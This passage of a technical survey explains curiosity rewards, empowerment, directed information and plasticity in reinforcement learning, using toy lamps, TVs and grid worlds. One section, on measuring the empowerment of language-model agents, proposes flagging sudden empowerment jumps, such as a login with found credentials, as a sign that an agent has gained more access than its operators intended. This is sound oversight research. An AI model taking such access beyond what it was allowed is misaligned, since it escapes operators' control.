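To keep only the learning term, a designer would subtract the noise from H(O | A). Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues take this approach in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, estimating which transitions are unpredictable, including those the agent's own actions make unpredictable. The agent's own randomness is harmless in this case because it cancels in the subtraction. The same happens in experimental design when an experimenter chooses a sensor at random and records the choice.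 The record's entropy goes up, but according to *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026), the extra entropy appears in both terms of the subtraction.

### Why an action is not evidence

Umbrellas and rain have positive mutual information because people tend to carry umbrellas when rain is forecast. Their mutual information doesn't measure control, since carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Mutual information measures control only if the action is an intervention, meaning that the agent sets its value and anything related to the hidden variable can influence the choice only through the history.

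An agent that chooses its actions from its history alone meets this condition. The history contains everything that could have influenced the choice, so the action gives no further information about W. The agent can still draw wrong conclusions if it treats its own choices as data.

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) explains the error with the example of a statistician modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number and updates her beliefs. She then uses her model to simulate the second number, which she would never count as new data because it only reflects what she already believes. Now suppose the source produces a third number that depends on her simulated one. She should learn from the third number, using the second to interpret it, but she must leave the probability of the second number out of her update.

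The second lamp shows what happens if an agent doesn't do this. Suppose the agent wants the light on but doesn't know the wiring. Its plan for normal wiring is to press the first button, and its plan for reversed wiring is to press the second. It tosses a coin to choose between them and presses the first button. Since only the plan for normal wiring leads to this press, an agent that applied Bayes' rule to its own action would become certain that the wiring was normal before seeing the light. It would also have expected the light to come on every time, because each plan works under the wiring it assumes, when in fact the light would stay off half the time. The agent would therefore calculate that the observation had zero entropy, with nothing to learn and nothing to control.

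If the agent treats the press as an intervention, its belief in normal wiring stays at ½ until the light responds, and the agent then learns the 1 bit shown for the lamp in the table. Ortega and Braun prove a general version of this for an agent that combines several experts, each suited to a different environment. They seek the agent whose behaviour has the smallest expected divergence from the right expert's. When past actions count as interventions, the only solution is an agent that updates its beliefs on observations alone.

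Recorded data requires the same care. If an expert always pressed whichever button turned the second lamp on, a recording would show the light on every time, and the buttons would seem to have no effect.

### A TV with a remote

Subtracting H(O | A) gives the TV in the room a score of zero because its buttons don't affect the picture. Suppose instead that the TV has a remote control with two buttons. One keeps the current picture, and the other picks one of the eight pictures at random, possibly the same one.

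Let p be the probability that the agent presses the button for a fresh picture. Such a press leaves 3 bits of uncertainty and the other button leaves none, so H(O | A) = 3p. The current picture stays on the screen with probability 1 − 7p/8, and each of the other seven appears with probability p/8. The control is therefore

I(O; A) = −(1 − 7p/8) log₂(1 − 7p/8) − 7 × (p/8) log₂(p/8) − 3p

This is zero if the agent always presses the same button. It is highest when p is about 0.45, where the observation's entropy of 2.07 bits consists of 0.72 bits of control and 1.35 bits of noise. Pressing each button half the time gives a value very close to this maximum.

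The agent can't choose which new picture appears, but it can choose whether the picture changes, and the screen usually shows which button it pressed. This is real control, and it is correct to measure it as such. The reward still fails as a guide to exploration, since an agent with only this TV would keep changing channels forever and learn nothing. Adding pictures makes the problem slightly worse. With a thousand pictures, a new draw almost never repeats the current one, so the maximum achievable control rises to 0.99 bits.

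Rewarding only the control part still limits how much reward a noisy TV can give. The control part can't exceed the entropy of the action, so a device with two buttons is never worth more than 1 bit, however many pictures it has. An ordinary lamp loses to any TV with more than two equally likely pictures under raw entropy, but it beats this TV under a control reward. However, a remote with four buttons, each bringing up random pictures from a separate channel, would be worth 2 bits, so the agent would leave the lamp for it.

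Experiments confirm that noise the agent can trigger is a serious problem for many current rewards. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) compared seven intrinsic rewards in small grid worlds where the agent has to find and use objects in the right order, then added random distractions that depended on the agent's actions. Five of the seven methods fell to almost no successes on all three tasks. One of these was prediction error with inverse-dynamics features, which do not filter out this noise, as with the TV in the maze. The other two methods measure how much several neural networks, trained on the same experience, disagree about what will happen next. The distraction did less harm in a puzzle with buttons, where one of the five failed methods did better with the noise than without it, for reasons the researchers could not explain. None of the seven rewards was the mutual information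 between actions and observations, so these results don't test the subtraction.

### Several objectives from one divergence

The identity divides the entropy of one observation and leaves open which parts an agent should want. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, start instead from a single aim and derive the separate objectives from it. They write x for everything the agent senses and z for the other random quantities in the system, such as its actions or its beliefs about hidden variables. The agent tries to bring the actual distribution p of these quantities as close as possible to a target distribution τ, which serves both as its model of the world and as a statement of its preferences. It does so by minimising

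D(p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)) = E[D(p(x | z) ‖ τ(x))] − E[log₂ τ(z | x) − log₂ p(z)]

E is the average over the actual distribution. The first term is small when the agent's observations match its preferences. The second measures how much easier it is to predict z after seeing x. It never exceeds the mutual information between x and z, and equals it when the target predicts z from x as well as possible. Where z includes past actions, Hafner and colleagues also treat them as interventions.

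Different choices of z and τ lead to different objectives:

| What z contains | Does the target link z to the observations? | Resulting objective |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not applicable | Entropy of observations |
| Actions | No | Entropy of actions |
| Actions | Yes | Empowerment |
| Skills, each a way of behaving that lasts many steps | Yes | Discovery of distinct skills |
| Hidden states or model parameters | Yes | Information gain |

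Empowerment and information gain correspond to the control and learning parts of the identity. If z contains both the action and the hidden variable, its mutual information with the observation is the sum of these two parts, which equals the observation's entropy minus the noise. An agent rewarded only for this sum would ignore the TV, open the box once and have no preference between the lamps.

The complete divergence also contains the preference term, which can make the agent seek noise again. If the agent has no preference among the room's 13 possible observations, the target gives each a probability of 1/13. The preference term is then log₂ 13 − H(O | A), or 3.70 − H(O | A), which gets smaller as the observation becomes noisier. The whole divergence is 3.70 − 1 = 2.70 bits for the lamp and 3.70 − 3 = 0.70 bits for the TV, so the agent, which minimises the divergence, chooses the TV. With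 uniform preferences, the terms add up to raw observation entropy again, even though one of them is the control reward that was meant to replace it.

Hafner and colleagues suggest using a flexible, learned model of the world as the target instead of uniform preferences. They argue that such an agent would seek out observations in proportion to how well it could learn to understand them, and avoid those its model can't predict. Whether it would avoid a TV therefore depends on how much probability the learned model assigns to random pictures. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments that could settle this.

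## Empowerment: how much an agent can influence what it later observes

An agent that always presses the lamp's "on" button has a control score of zero because its action never varies, even though it could turn the light off at any time. Empowerment measures this available influence, whether or not the agent uses it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the appeal with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't thought through when they might need one.

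### The capacity of an agent's actions

In communication engineering, a channel is anything that turns a sent signal into a received one, usually with some noise. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between the two signals that a sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each one. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied this idea to an agent that sends by acting and receives by observing. The agent performs n actions from a state s, and the signal arrives in the observation after the last action. Its empowerment is

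Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ | s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of actions, and the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. If the agent can't see the whole state, its history h replaces s.

Because empowerment takes the maximum over policies, it doesn't depend on how the agent usually acts. Mutual information under a particular policy can be low because the agent has no influence or because it isn't using the influence it has. The maximum is low only when the agent lacks influence. For each of the four devices in the room, pressing the two buttons equally often gives the maximum, so the empowerment of a single press equals the control score calculated earlier. Only the TV with a remote needs a slightly uneven mix.

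If the choice of device counts as part of the action, the agent in the room can reliably produce six results once it knows the wiring: either state of the first lamp, either state of the second, a look at the box, or a picture on the TV. Its empowerment is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. The TV counts as only one result, however many pictures it has, because the agent can't choose which picture appears. Before the agent knows the wiring, the second lamp also counts as only one result, and the empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

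The action distribution that attains the maximum is hypothetical, and the agent doesn't normally follow it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. Empowerment is highest at the peak, where every trail down is open. The maximising distribution would send the hiker down a random trail to a place with fewer options, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there.

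The agent treats Eₙ(s), its empowerment in state s, as a reward for being in that state. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) uses the simplest version, in which the agent takes the action with the highest expected empowerment one step later. Recent papers call the maximum mutual information "potential empowerment" and the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour "effective empowerment". Over a single step, effective empowerment is the control part of the identity.

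Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment, like the one-step control reward, is not designed for exploration, so they see it as a complement to curiosity.

### Counting outcomes in a grid

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has one fixed result, so H(O | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(O). This entropy is highest when all the observations the agent can bring about are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of those observations.

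Klyubin and colleagues used a grid in which the agent can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. On an open floor, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. The table compares this count with the counts for an agent that starts in a corner or at the end of a long, straight corridor one cell wide. It assumes that an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

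| Starting place | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 61 cells, 5.93 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |
| Dead end | 2 cells, 1 bit | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

Moving at random falls slightly short of these values. Of the 25 sequences of two actions on the open floor, five return the agent to where it started, while only one reaches each of the four farthest cells. If all 25 are equally likely, the mutual information is 3.54 bits. Mohamed and Rezende show that the maximum requires dividing each sequence's probability by the number of sequences that end in the same place. The agent then finishes in each of the 13 cells equally often, which gives 3.70 bits.

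In a 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment was generally highest in cells with short average routes to the rest of the maze. They also explain that empowerment would differ from a measure of distance if a predator were present. A dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. A cell near the predator could have low empowerment even at the centre of the maze.

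### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When actions have random results, counting is no longer enough. The standard method for finding the capacity is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts with a guess at the best action distribution and improves it in four steps:

1. Give every action the same probability, p(a).
2. Calculate how often each observation would occur, p(o) = Σ p(a) p(o | a).
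3. For each action, calculate D(a) = D(p(o | a) ‖ p(o)), which measures how far its results differ from the average.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power D(a), rescale the results so that they sum to 1, and go back to step 2.

The fourth step makes actions with distinctive results more common. This moves the average towards their results, so they become less distinctive. The process settles when every action still in use has the same divergence, which is the capacity.

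This time the agent chooses whether to toss the fair coin or the two-headed coin from the drawer, and it observes only heads or tails. If the agent chooses each coin half the time, heads has probability ¾ and tails ¼. The divergence is log₂(1 ÷ ¾) = 0.415 bits for the two-headed coin and ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 0.208 bits for the fair coin. Their average, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information under the starting guess. It equals the information gain in the original example because mutual information is symmetric.

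Raising 2 to the power of each divergence gives 1.333 for the two-headed coin and 1.155 for the fair one. Multiplying each by ½ and rescaling gives new probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464, and the mutual information rises to 0.317 bits. Further rounds bring the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Both divergences are then 0.322 bits, so the agent's one-step empowerment is 0.322 bits.

Each round takes little computation with two actions, but over several steps the algorithm needs a separate entry for every sequence of actions. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Mohamed and Rezende give the computation as proportional to NⁿS², for N actions, n steps and S states. The number of states can be a worse problem than the number of sequences, since a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values.

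### Guessing the actions from the result

Mohamed and Rezende avoid listing all the sequences and outcomes by turning the problem round. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also measures how much the final observation reveals about the actions:

I(A; O) = H(A) − H(A | O)

They train a neural network, called a decoder, to guess which actions led from one state to another. If q(a | o) is the probability the decoder gives to the correct actions, then

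I(A; O) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a | o)]

The two sides are equal when the decoder is as good as possible, and any error lowers the right-hand side. With the two coins chosen equally often, the best decoder gives the two-headed coin a probability of ⅔ after heads, and the bound equals the true value of 0.311 bits. A decoder that gave each coin ½ after heads would lower the bound to 0.25 bits. Training alternates between improving the decoder and adjusting the action distribution to raise the bound. This requires examples of what the agent did and where it ended up, but no model of the world.

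In rooms with at most 400 states, Mohamed and Rezende compared this estimate, computed from images, with the exact value from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The two agreed closely on which places had the highest empowerment, such as the centre of a large room or near the doors between two rooms. The method also worked where listing the states would be impractical. In one example, an agent walled off a corridor to protect itself from flowing lava. In another, empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened.

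A low empowerment estimate for a place can be hard to interpret, because the agent may have little influence there or the decoder may have learned too little about it. If the agent avoids places with low estimates, the decoder gets few chances to learn more about them.

### Treating the world as a straight line

The positions and forces of a robot vary continuously, so it has no separate outcomes to count. A common approximation treats the robot's response to small pushes as linear. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, write the final state as

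x ≈ x₀ + Fu + ε

Here u is the whole sequence of actions, x₀ is the state the robot would reach without acting, and the matrix F gives the effect of each action on each part of the final state. ε is random noise with a bell-curve distribution. Without this noise, the robot could distinguish infinitely many final states, so its empowerment would be infinite.

This channel splits into independent directions of movement. If the agent puts power P into a direction with gain g, that direction carries ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N) bits, where N is the noise variance. The agent's total power is limited, and a formula called water-filling gives the best way to divide it among the directions. For example, with gains of 2 and 1, one unit of power and one unit of noise, the best division puts ⅞ of the power into the stronger direction and gives 1.17 bits, compared with 1.08 for an equal split.

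Earlier controllers computed this value around the path the robot would follow if it did nothing, and pushed the robot towards higher empowerment. Chung and colleagues instead compute it around each candidate sequence of actions. A planner simulates many sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again.

They tested this on three pendulum tasks, each starting with the pendulum hanging down. They measured success as the share of time the pendulum spent upright after the initial swing. With one standard planner, empowerment alone achieved 59% for a single pendulum, 76% for a pendulum on a cart and 3% for a double pendulum. Adding a task reward for being upright raised these to 100%, 99% and 46%. The task reward alone failed every time, because the planner almost never found a sequence of actions that earned any reward. These tasks suit empowerment unusually well, because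 small pushes in upright positions have large effects later, which gives those positions high empowerment.

### Skills in place of action sequences

A skill is a policy with a label, z. An agent might have one skill for walking left and another for walking right, each lasting many steps. Replacing sequences of actions with skills gives

E(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | s)

where S₊ is the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely, and the maximum is over the sets of skills the agent could have. The number of skills doesn't have to grow with the horizon. Skills can also react to what happens along the way, so they can provide more influence than a sequence fixed in advance.

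Any set of skills the agent has learned gives a lower bound on this maximum. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) uses this bound to train two policies together. A skill policy receives a random label and earns reward when a classifier can identify the label from where the agent ends up. The average of this reward estimates the empowerment of the starting state. A second policy uses that estimate as its reward and learns to reach states from which the skills work well. In each training episode, the agent follows the second policy and then a randomly chosen skill.

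Ji and colleagues tested the method on *Crafter*, a survival game like a two-dimensional *Minecraft*. After a billion steps of training without any score, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt. The best earlier result they cite for intrinsic rewards, with the same amount of training, was about 5.5. The agent collected materials, made tools and avoided or killed enemies. Early in training, it also surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables as a defence. This and the other detailed examples come from single training runs.

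In simulations by Ji and colleagues, a four-legged robot went to the middle of an arena, and its skills carried it outwards in different directions. When the researchers defined empowerment over the position of a ball instead of the whole scene, the robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick it around. Mohamed and Rezende's method, run for comparison, left the robot largely stationary in both versions.

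These results depended on what the researchers chose to measure. In *Crafter*, they counted only influence over the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because precise control over health would include a skill for losing it. Many achievements involve collecting or making things, so this choice probably also helped the score. With the robot, one version of the classifier learned to recognise skills from tiny movements, which gave a high estimate of mutual information without any useful behaviour.

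### What high empowerment says about a place

Researchers had long observed that places with high empowerment tended to be central. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, by Ji and colleagues, proves a precise version of this. Each skill gives a probability distribution over future states. The best compromise between these is the distribution that makes the largest KL divergence from any of them to it as small as possible. Empowerment equals that largest divergence, so it acts as the radius of what the agent can reach. For the two coins, the compromise is a coin that lands heads eight times in ten, and both real coins are 0.322 bits from it.

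The centre in this sense need not be the physical centre. In one small grid, a key gave access to extra areas, and the agent fetched the key before going to the middle. In another, a wall with a single doorway divided the space, and with a long horizon, empowerment was highest at the doorway, where the agent's choice of direction most affects where it ends up. With a short horizon, the middle of each half also scored highly.

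The same paper partly supports the idea that being in such a place helps with tasks the agent learns about later. Suppose a task assigns an independent random reward to every state, and the agent picks the skill that best suits the task. In a world with separate, countable states, the average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information the agent's skills carry. This is only a guaranteed minimum, so it doesn't imply that a place with more empowerment is always better.

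For example, suppose each of three destinations has a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. From one place, the agent can reliably reach either of the first two. Its empowerment is 1 bit, and the better of the two rewards averages 0.56. From another place, the agent can aim at any of the three, but it reaches its target only 80% of the time and lands on each of the others 10% of the time. Its empowerment is only 0.66 bits, but its average reward when it aims for the best destination is higher, at 0.59.

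The mismatch between empowerment and reward can be larger in continuous worlds. If an agent can distinguish extremely small differences in position, its empowerment can be arbitrarily high within a tiny region where all the rewards are nearly the same. Empowerment is also unrelated to reward in tasks that reward only things outside the agent's control. A general-purpose drive for empowerment therefore prepares an agent for tasks only to the extent that the agent can influence what those tasks reward.

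*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from recordings alone. This is difficult because a recording doesn't show which skill the agent was following. The method defines 50 skills of its own and learns where each would lead by joining up single recorded steps. It adjusts the skills to make their destinations easier to tell apart, with a penalty for moving too far from the recorded actions.

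In the resulting map of a maze, empowerment peaked at corridor junctions and was low in dead ends. In a maze with teleporters that sent the agent to random places, empowerment dropped sharply at their entrances, as it should, because the agent can't control where it lands. The exact values are impractical to compute in these worlds, so Garg and colleagues judged the maps by eye. Four existing estimators that they adapted to recordings failed to produce comparable maps.

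They then used the estimate to help agents explore while learning to reach goals. Rewarding empowerment directly could keep an agent at a junction forever, so they based the bonus on the highest empowerment anywhere along the agent's path, which doesn't penalise it for moving on. The bonus improved learning on five combinations of task and recorded data and made little difference on the others.

### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

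Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use empowerment to evaluate agents instead of training them. Their method, EELMA, uses records of a language model acting in a text environment to estimate the model's effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between its current action and a later state.

EELMA uses a language-embedding model to convert each state and action into a list of numbers. It trains networks to distinguish the state that came later from states in other records. The networks score candidate states in two ways, one using the current state and the action, and the other using the current state alone. The difference between the two scores, averaged over the records, measures how much the action helps to predict the future.

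Song and colleagues tested EELMA on a small grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also estimate empowerment by counting. The two estimates agreed closely. When they described the same states in varied wording, counting became much less accurate because it treated each wording as a new state, while EELMA was hardly affected. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut the agent's effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and its task performance also fell.

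They also tested three OpenAI models on WebArena, a set of realistic websites on which agents carry out tasks. On three of the four types of site, effective empowerment and task reward had correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. With only three models, even a correlation of 0.94 is weak evidence. The grid and puzzle experiments provide stronger evidence because they compared more models and settings.

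The link between effective empowerment and ability also depends on giving the agent varied goals. A skilled agent with one fixed goal might always take the same action in a given state, and its effective empowerment would then be zero. An agent's effective empowerment can therefore fall because it pursues fewer goals, with no loss of ability.

In another test, an agent had to find a username and password and log in to a shop's administration page. Typing valid details scored an average of 0.365 bits, compared with −0.127 for invalid ones. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to flag moments when an agent gains access to more than its operators intended. The scores are imprecise, though. The exact value for an action is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so estimation error must have lowered the average for invalid details by at least 0.127 bits.

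### Horizon, sensors and actions

Empowerment at a given place depends on how far ahead the agent looks (its horizon), what it can sense and what it can do. If the horizon is too short for the agent to reach a door, having the key doesn't increase its empowerment. But a very long horizon can remove the differences between places. In a maze of 100 connected cells, an agent with enough steps can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere. Chung and colleagues found that looking further ahead did not always improve control of their simulated robots, and they describe the choice of horizon as an open problem.

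Klyubin and colleagues showed the effect of sensors by adding a box to their open grid. If the agent could push the box and see where it was, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it. If the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as though the box weren't there. When the box was fixed in place, seeing it did not change empowerment, because the agent could not affect the sensor's reading.

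An extra action increases empowerment if it has a new, visible result, even a useless one, but not if it duplicates the result of an existing action. For example, a panel of twenty lamps, each with its own switch, gives 20 bits of empowerment to an agent that can press twenty times. This is as much as a choice between about a million different places, so the agent would prefer being at the panel to being almost anywhere else.

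This dependence is reasonable for a measure of influence, because how much an agent can do depends on its body and senses, and Klyubin and colleagues wanted a quantity that would adapt to both. It is more of a problem for the claim that empowerment is a universal objective that needs no task. A designer who chooses to count the inventory but not hunger, or the ball but not the robot's legs, has already specified a good deal of what the agent should do. Evolution may have made this choice for animals by shaping their senses around what mattered for survival. An artificial agent that observes every pixel has no such filter, and it may value a panel of lamps above anything its designer intended.

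## Empowerment when the agent can react to what it sees

The original definition of empowerment compares sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. Researchers call this version "open-loop" because the agent can't look at the result of one action before choosing the next. Looking wouldn't increase the agent's influence if every action had a fixed result, but in a noisy world, an agent that can correct for what goes wrong may have far more influence than its open-loop empowerment suggests.

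Suppose the room of devices also contains a flickering lamp. Whichever button the agent presses first, a coin toss inside the lamp decides whether the light is on or off. On the second press, one button leaves the light as it is and the other switches it.

An agent that fixes both presses in advance can choose among four sequences, but each leaves the light on half the time. The final state of the light gives no information about the sequence, so the agent's two-step empowerment is 0. If the agent can look at the light before the second press, it can control the final state. To end with the light on, it presses "keep" if the light is on and "switch" if it is off. To end with the light off, it does the opposite. Both plans always work, so if the agent chooses between them with equal probability, the mutual information between the plan and the final state is 1 bit, the maximum for a light that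 is either on or off. Closed-loop empowerment is the version of empowerment that allows such plans.

An agent may avoid a place it underrates. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with ordinary rewards. Going up leads at random to one of two places. In one, going up again earns 30 and going down earns nothing, and in the other these rewards are swapped. Going down at the start earns a certain 20. A fixed plan that starts by going up earns 15 on average, so an agent that can't see which place it has reached goes down at the start. If it can see, it goes up and then always picks the move that earns 30.

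*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world where the same thing happens to empowerment. A narrow corridor leads to an open square with cells arranged like a chessboard. On one colour, only left and right are safe moves, and on the other, only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves also fail at random, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on. Open-loop empowerment was low throughout the square and fell as the sequences got longer, which would make the corridor look better. With skills that responded to its position, the agent learned to reach different parts of the square safely.

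### Process empowerment

Learned skills give only a lower bound on what the agent could do. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, define an exact quantity instead:

E(s) = max I(O₁, …, Oₙ₋₁, A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ | s)

The maximum is over all policies that choose each action using the earlier actions and observations. As with open-loop empowerment, these policies are hypothetical. The researchers compute the maximum with an extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm that has a separate policy for each step and updates these policies until they converge. Without noise, the result equals open-loop empowerment.

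In their first test, the Windy Bridge, a three-cell bridge connects a narrow strip of land on the left to a large open area on the right. Wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and falling into the water kills it. Open-loop empowerment dropped towards the middle of the bridge, because many fixed action sequences ended in the water, and recovered only on the far side. An agent following it would therefore stay on the left. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge. Stronger wind lowered both values but widened the gap between them.

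The other two tests combined empowerment with a simple controller designed for easier conditions. In Hallway, the controller always pushed the agent to the right, where a horseshoe-shaped obstacle could trap it. Without noise, an agent looking three steps ahead got round the obstacle with either kind of empowerment. When a fifth of its moves were replaced with random ones, only process empowerment still worked. In Race, the controller drove the agent round a track but steered it off the edge in a few places. With random moves a quarter of the time, open-loop empowerment failed almost completely, while process empowerment still worked.

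Tiomkin and colleagues designed these small worlds to show the difference, and they illustrate the last two results with example paths instead of success rates. Process empowerment is also harder to compute, because a policy has to specify a response to every possible history.

A more basic problem is that the definition also counts randomness that the agent only watches, because it measures how well the earlier observations and the actions together predict the final observation. Suppose the flickering lamp's "switch" button breaks, so that both buttons keep the light as it is. The final light then always matches the first one, and process empowerment is 1 bit even though the agent has no influence. A TV that picked one of eight pictures at random and then froze would give the agent 3 bits.

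Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes this kind of noise. They describe a stricter version that would let actions depend on observations but count only the effect of the actions. They do not yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it. Some of the gap they found on the Windy Bridge may therefore be noise rather than extra control.

### Directed information

Ordinary mutual information has a related problem when actions respond to observations. Suppose an agent watching the original TV presses the first button after any of four pictures and the second button after any of the other four. The buttons still have no effect, but over two steps the mutual information between the presses and the pictures is 1 bit, because the second press depends on the first picture. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show that the influence runs from the TV to the agent.

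Directed information separates the two directions by following the order of events. With each action coming just before the observation of the same number, the directed information from actions to observations is

I(A → O) = I(A₁; O₁) + I(A₁, A₂; O₂ | O₁) + …

Each term measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already reveal. For the TV, every term is zero. The frozen TV also scores zero, because its first picture already predicts the rest. In the other direction,

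I(O → A) = I(O₁; A₂ | A₁) + I(O₁, O₂; A₃ | A₁, A₂) + …

This sum starts with the second action because the agent has seen nothing before the first. It equals 1 bit for the agent watching the TV over two steps.

The idea comes from communication theory. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, trace it to a theory of two-way communication that Marko published in 1973 and to Massey's definition of directed information in 1990. In 2005, Massey and Massey proved a conservation law, which says that the two directions add up to the ordinary mutual information between the complete sequences:

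I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with pointing out in 2010 that directed information could simplify the calculation of closed-loop empowerment. Empowerment is then the largest directed information, I(A → O), that any policy could achieve, including policies that react to observations. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain that this is never smaller than open-loop empowerment, because the policies compared include fixed action sequences and the observation sequence includes the final observation.

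For the flickering lamp, the new definition correctly gives 1 bit. But an agent that presses "keep" or "switch" at random without looking also scores 1 bit, because anyone who sees the light before and after can tell which button it pressed. The agent has influenced the light without achieving any particular result.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this distinction precise. They suppose that an agent has a goal and an observer watches the resulting sequence of states. The observer can learn no more about the goal than the directed information from actions to states, which is at most the agent's closed-loop empowerment. The gaps can be large. When the agent presses at random, the directed information is 1 bit, but the observer learns nothing about any goal from the lights. If an agent always turned the light off when it wanted it on, and on when it wanted it off, the observer could learn its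 goal completely, but the agent would never achieve it. In simulations of randomly generated worlds, empowerment, information about the goal and success at reaching goals were correlated, but they had the same best state only about half the time.

Directed information is not a complete test of causation. An unrecorded factor that affects both the actions and the observations can make it positive even when neither influences the other. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel (2025) calls directed information "less powerful than a full causal language".

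### Influencing and being influenced

Abel and colleagues define empowerment as the directed information from an agent's actions to its observations, and plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions. An agent that ignores everything it observes has zero plasticity. They extend both definitions to any chosen periods, so one can measure how much an agent's observations in the morning affected its actions in the afternoon.

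The definitions treat the agent and its environment symmetrically. Each receives signals from the other and sends signals back, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. When two people play poker, one player's influence over the other is the other's responsiveness to the first.

Their main theorem limits the sum of empowerment and plasticity for a particular agent in a particular environment. It assumes that the agent and the environment take turns and that each has a finite set of possible signals. It assumes nothing about rewards, and the environment may depend on its entire past. Empowerment and plasticity over the same periods add up to a single mutual information, by a generalised form of the conservation law. This sum can't exceed the maximum information that the observations or the actions could carry, whichever is smaller.

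With two presses and two lights, the limit for the flickering lamp is 2 bits. The three agents in the table all choose their first press at random.

| Rule for the second press | Empowerment | Plasticity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always end with the light on | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| End with the light on if the first press used the first button, and off otherwise | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

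The third agent uses its first press to record what the light should do. It responds to the first light and determines the last one, so it both influences the light and is influenced by it. The sum of these two influences has reached the limit, so no other agent with this interface could have more of one without less of the other.

Abel and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the environment sends random signals and the agent copies them. The agent's plasticity reaches the limit and its empowerment is zero. They also describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever works more reliably in each room to the right, and in the last room the mouse has complete control of the light. Moving right gives the mouse more influence but less to respond to. However, the room only determines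 how much plasticity and empowerment are possible, so a mouse in the leftmost room that ignored the light would have no plasticity.

Under the theorem, an agent doesn't always have to give up power to learn. An agent well below the limit can increase both quantities, as Abel said in a talk described in Hadi's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*. The limit also applies only when both quantities are measured over the same periods, so an agent can respond strongly to what it observes at first and exert more influence later, as it does with the second lamp.

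Plasticity also differs from learning. A thermostat that follows one fixed rule has positive plasticity because its actions depend on the temperature, while an agent that opens the sealed box and remembers the bit, but never acts on it, has zero plasticity. Plasticity is also zero in every deterministic environment, even for an agent that must learn its way through a maze, because the agent's actions determine everything it will see. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on an agent's beliefs or memory instead, which could avoid this result.

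The second agent in the table always achieves its goal of having the light on, but its empowerment is zero, as it is for any agent that always brings about the same result. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system counts as an agent only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. This is a problem because their test would exclude the second agent but could include one that sometimes failed to turn the light on.

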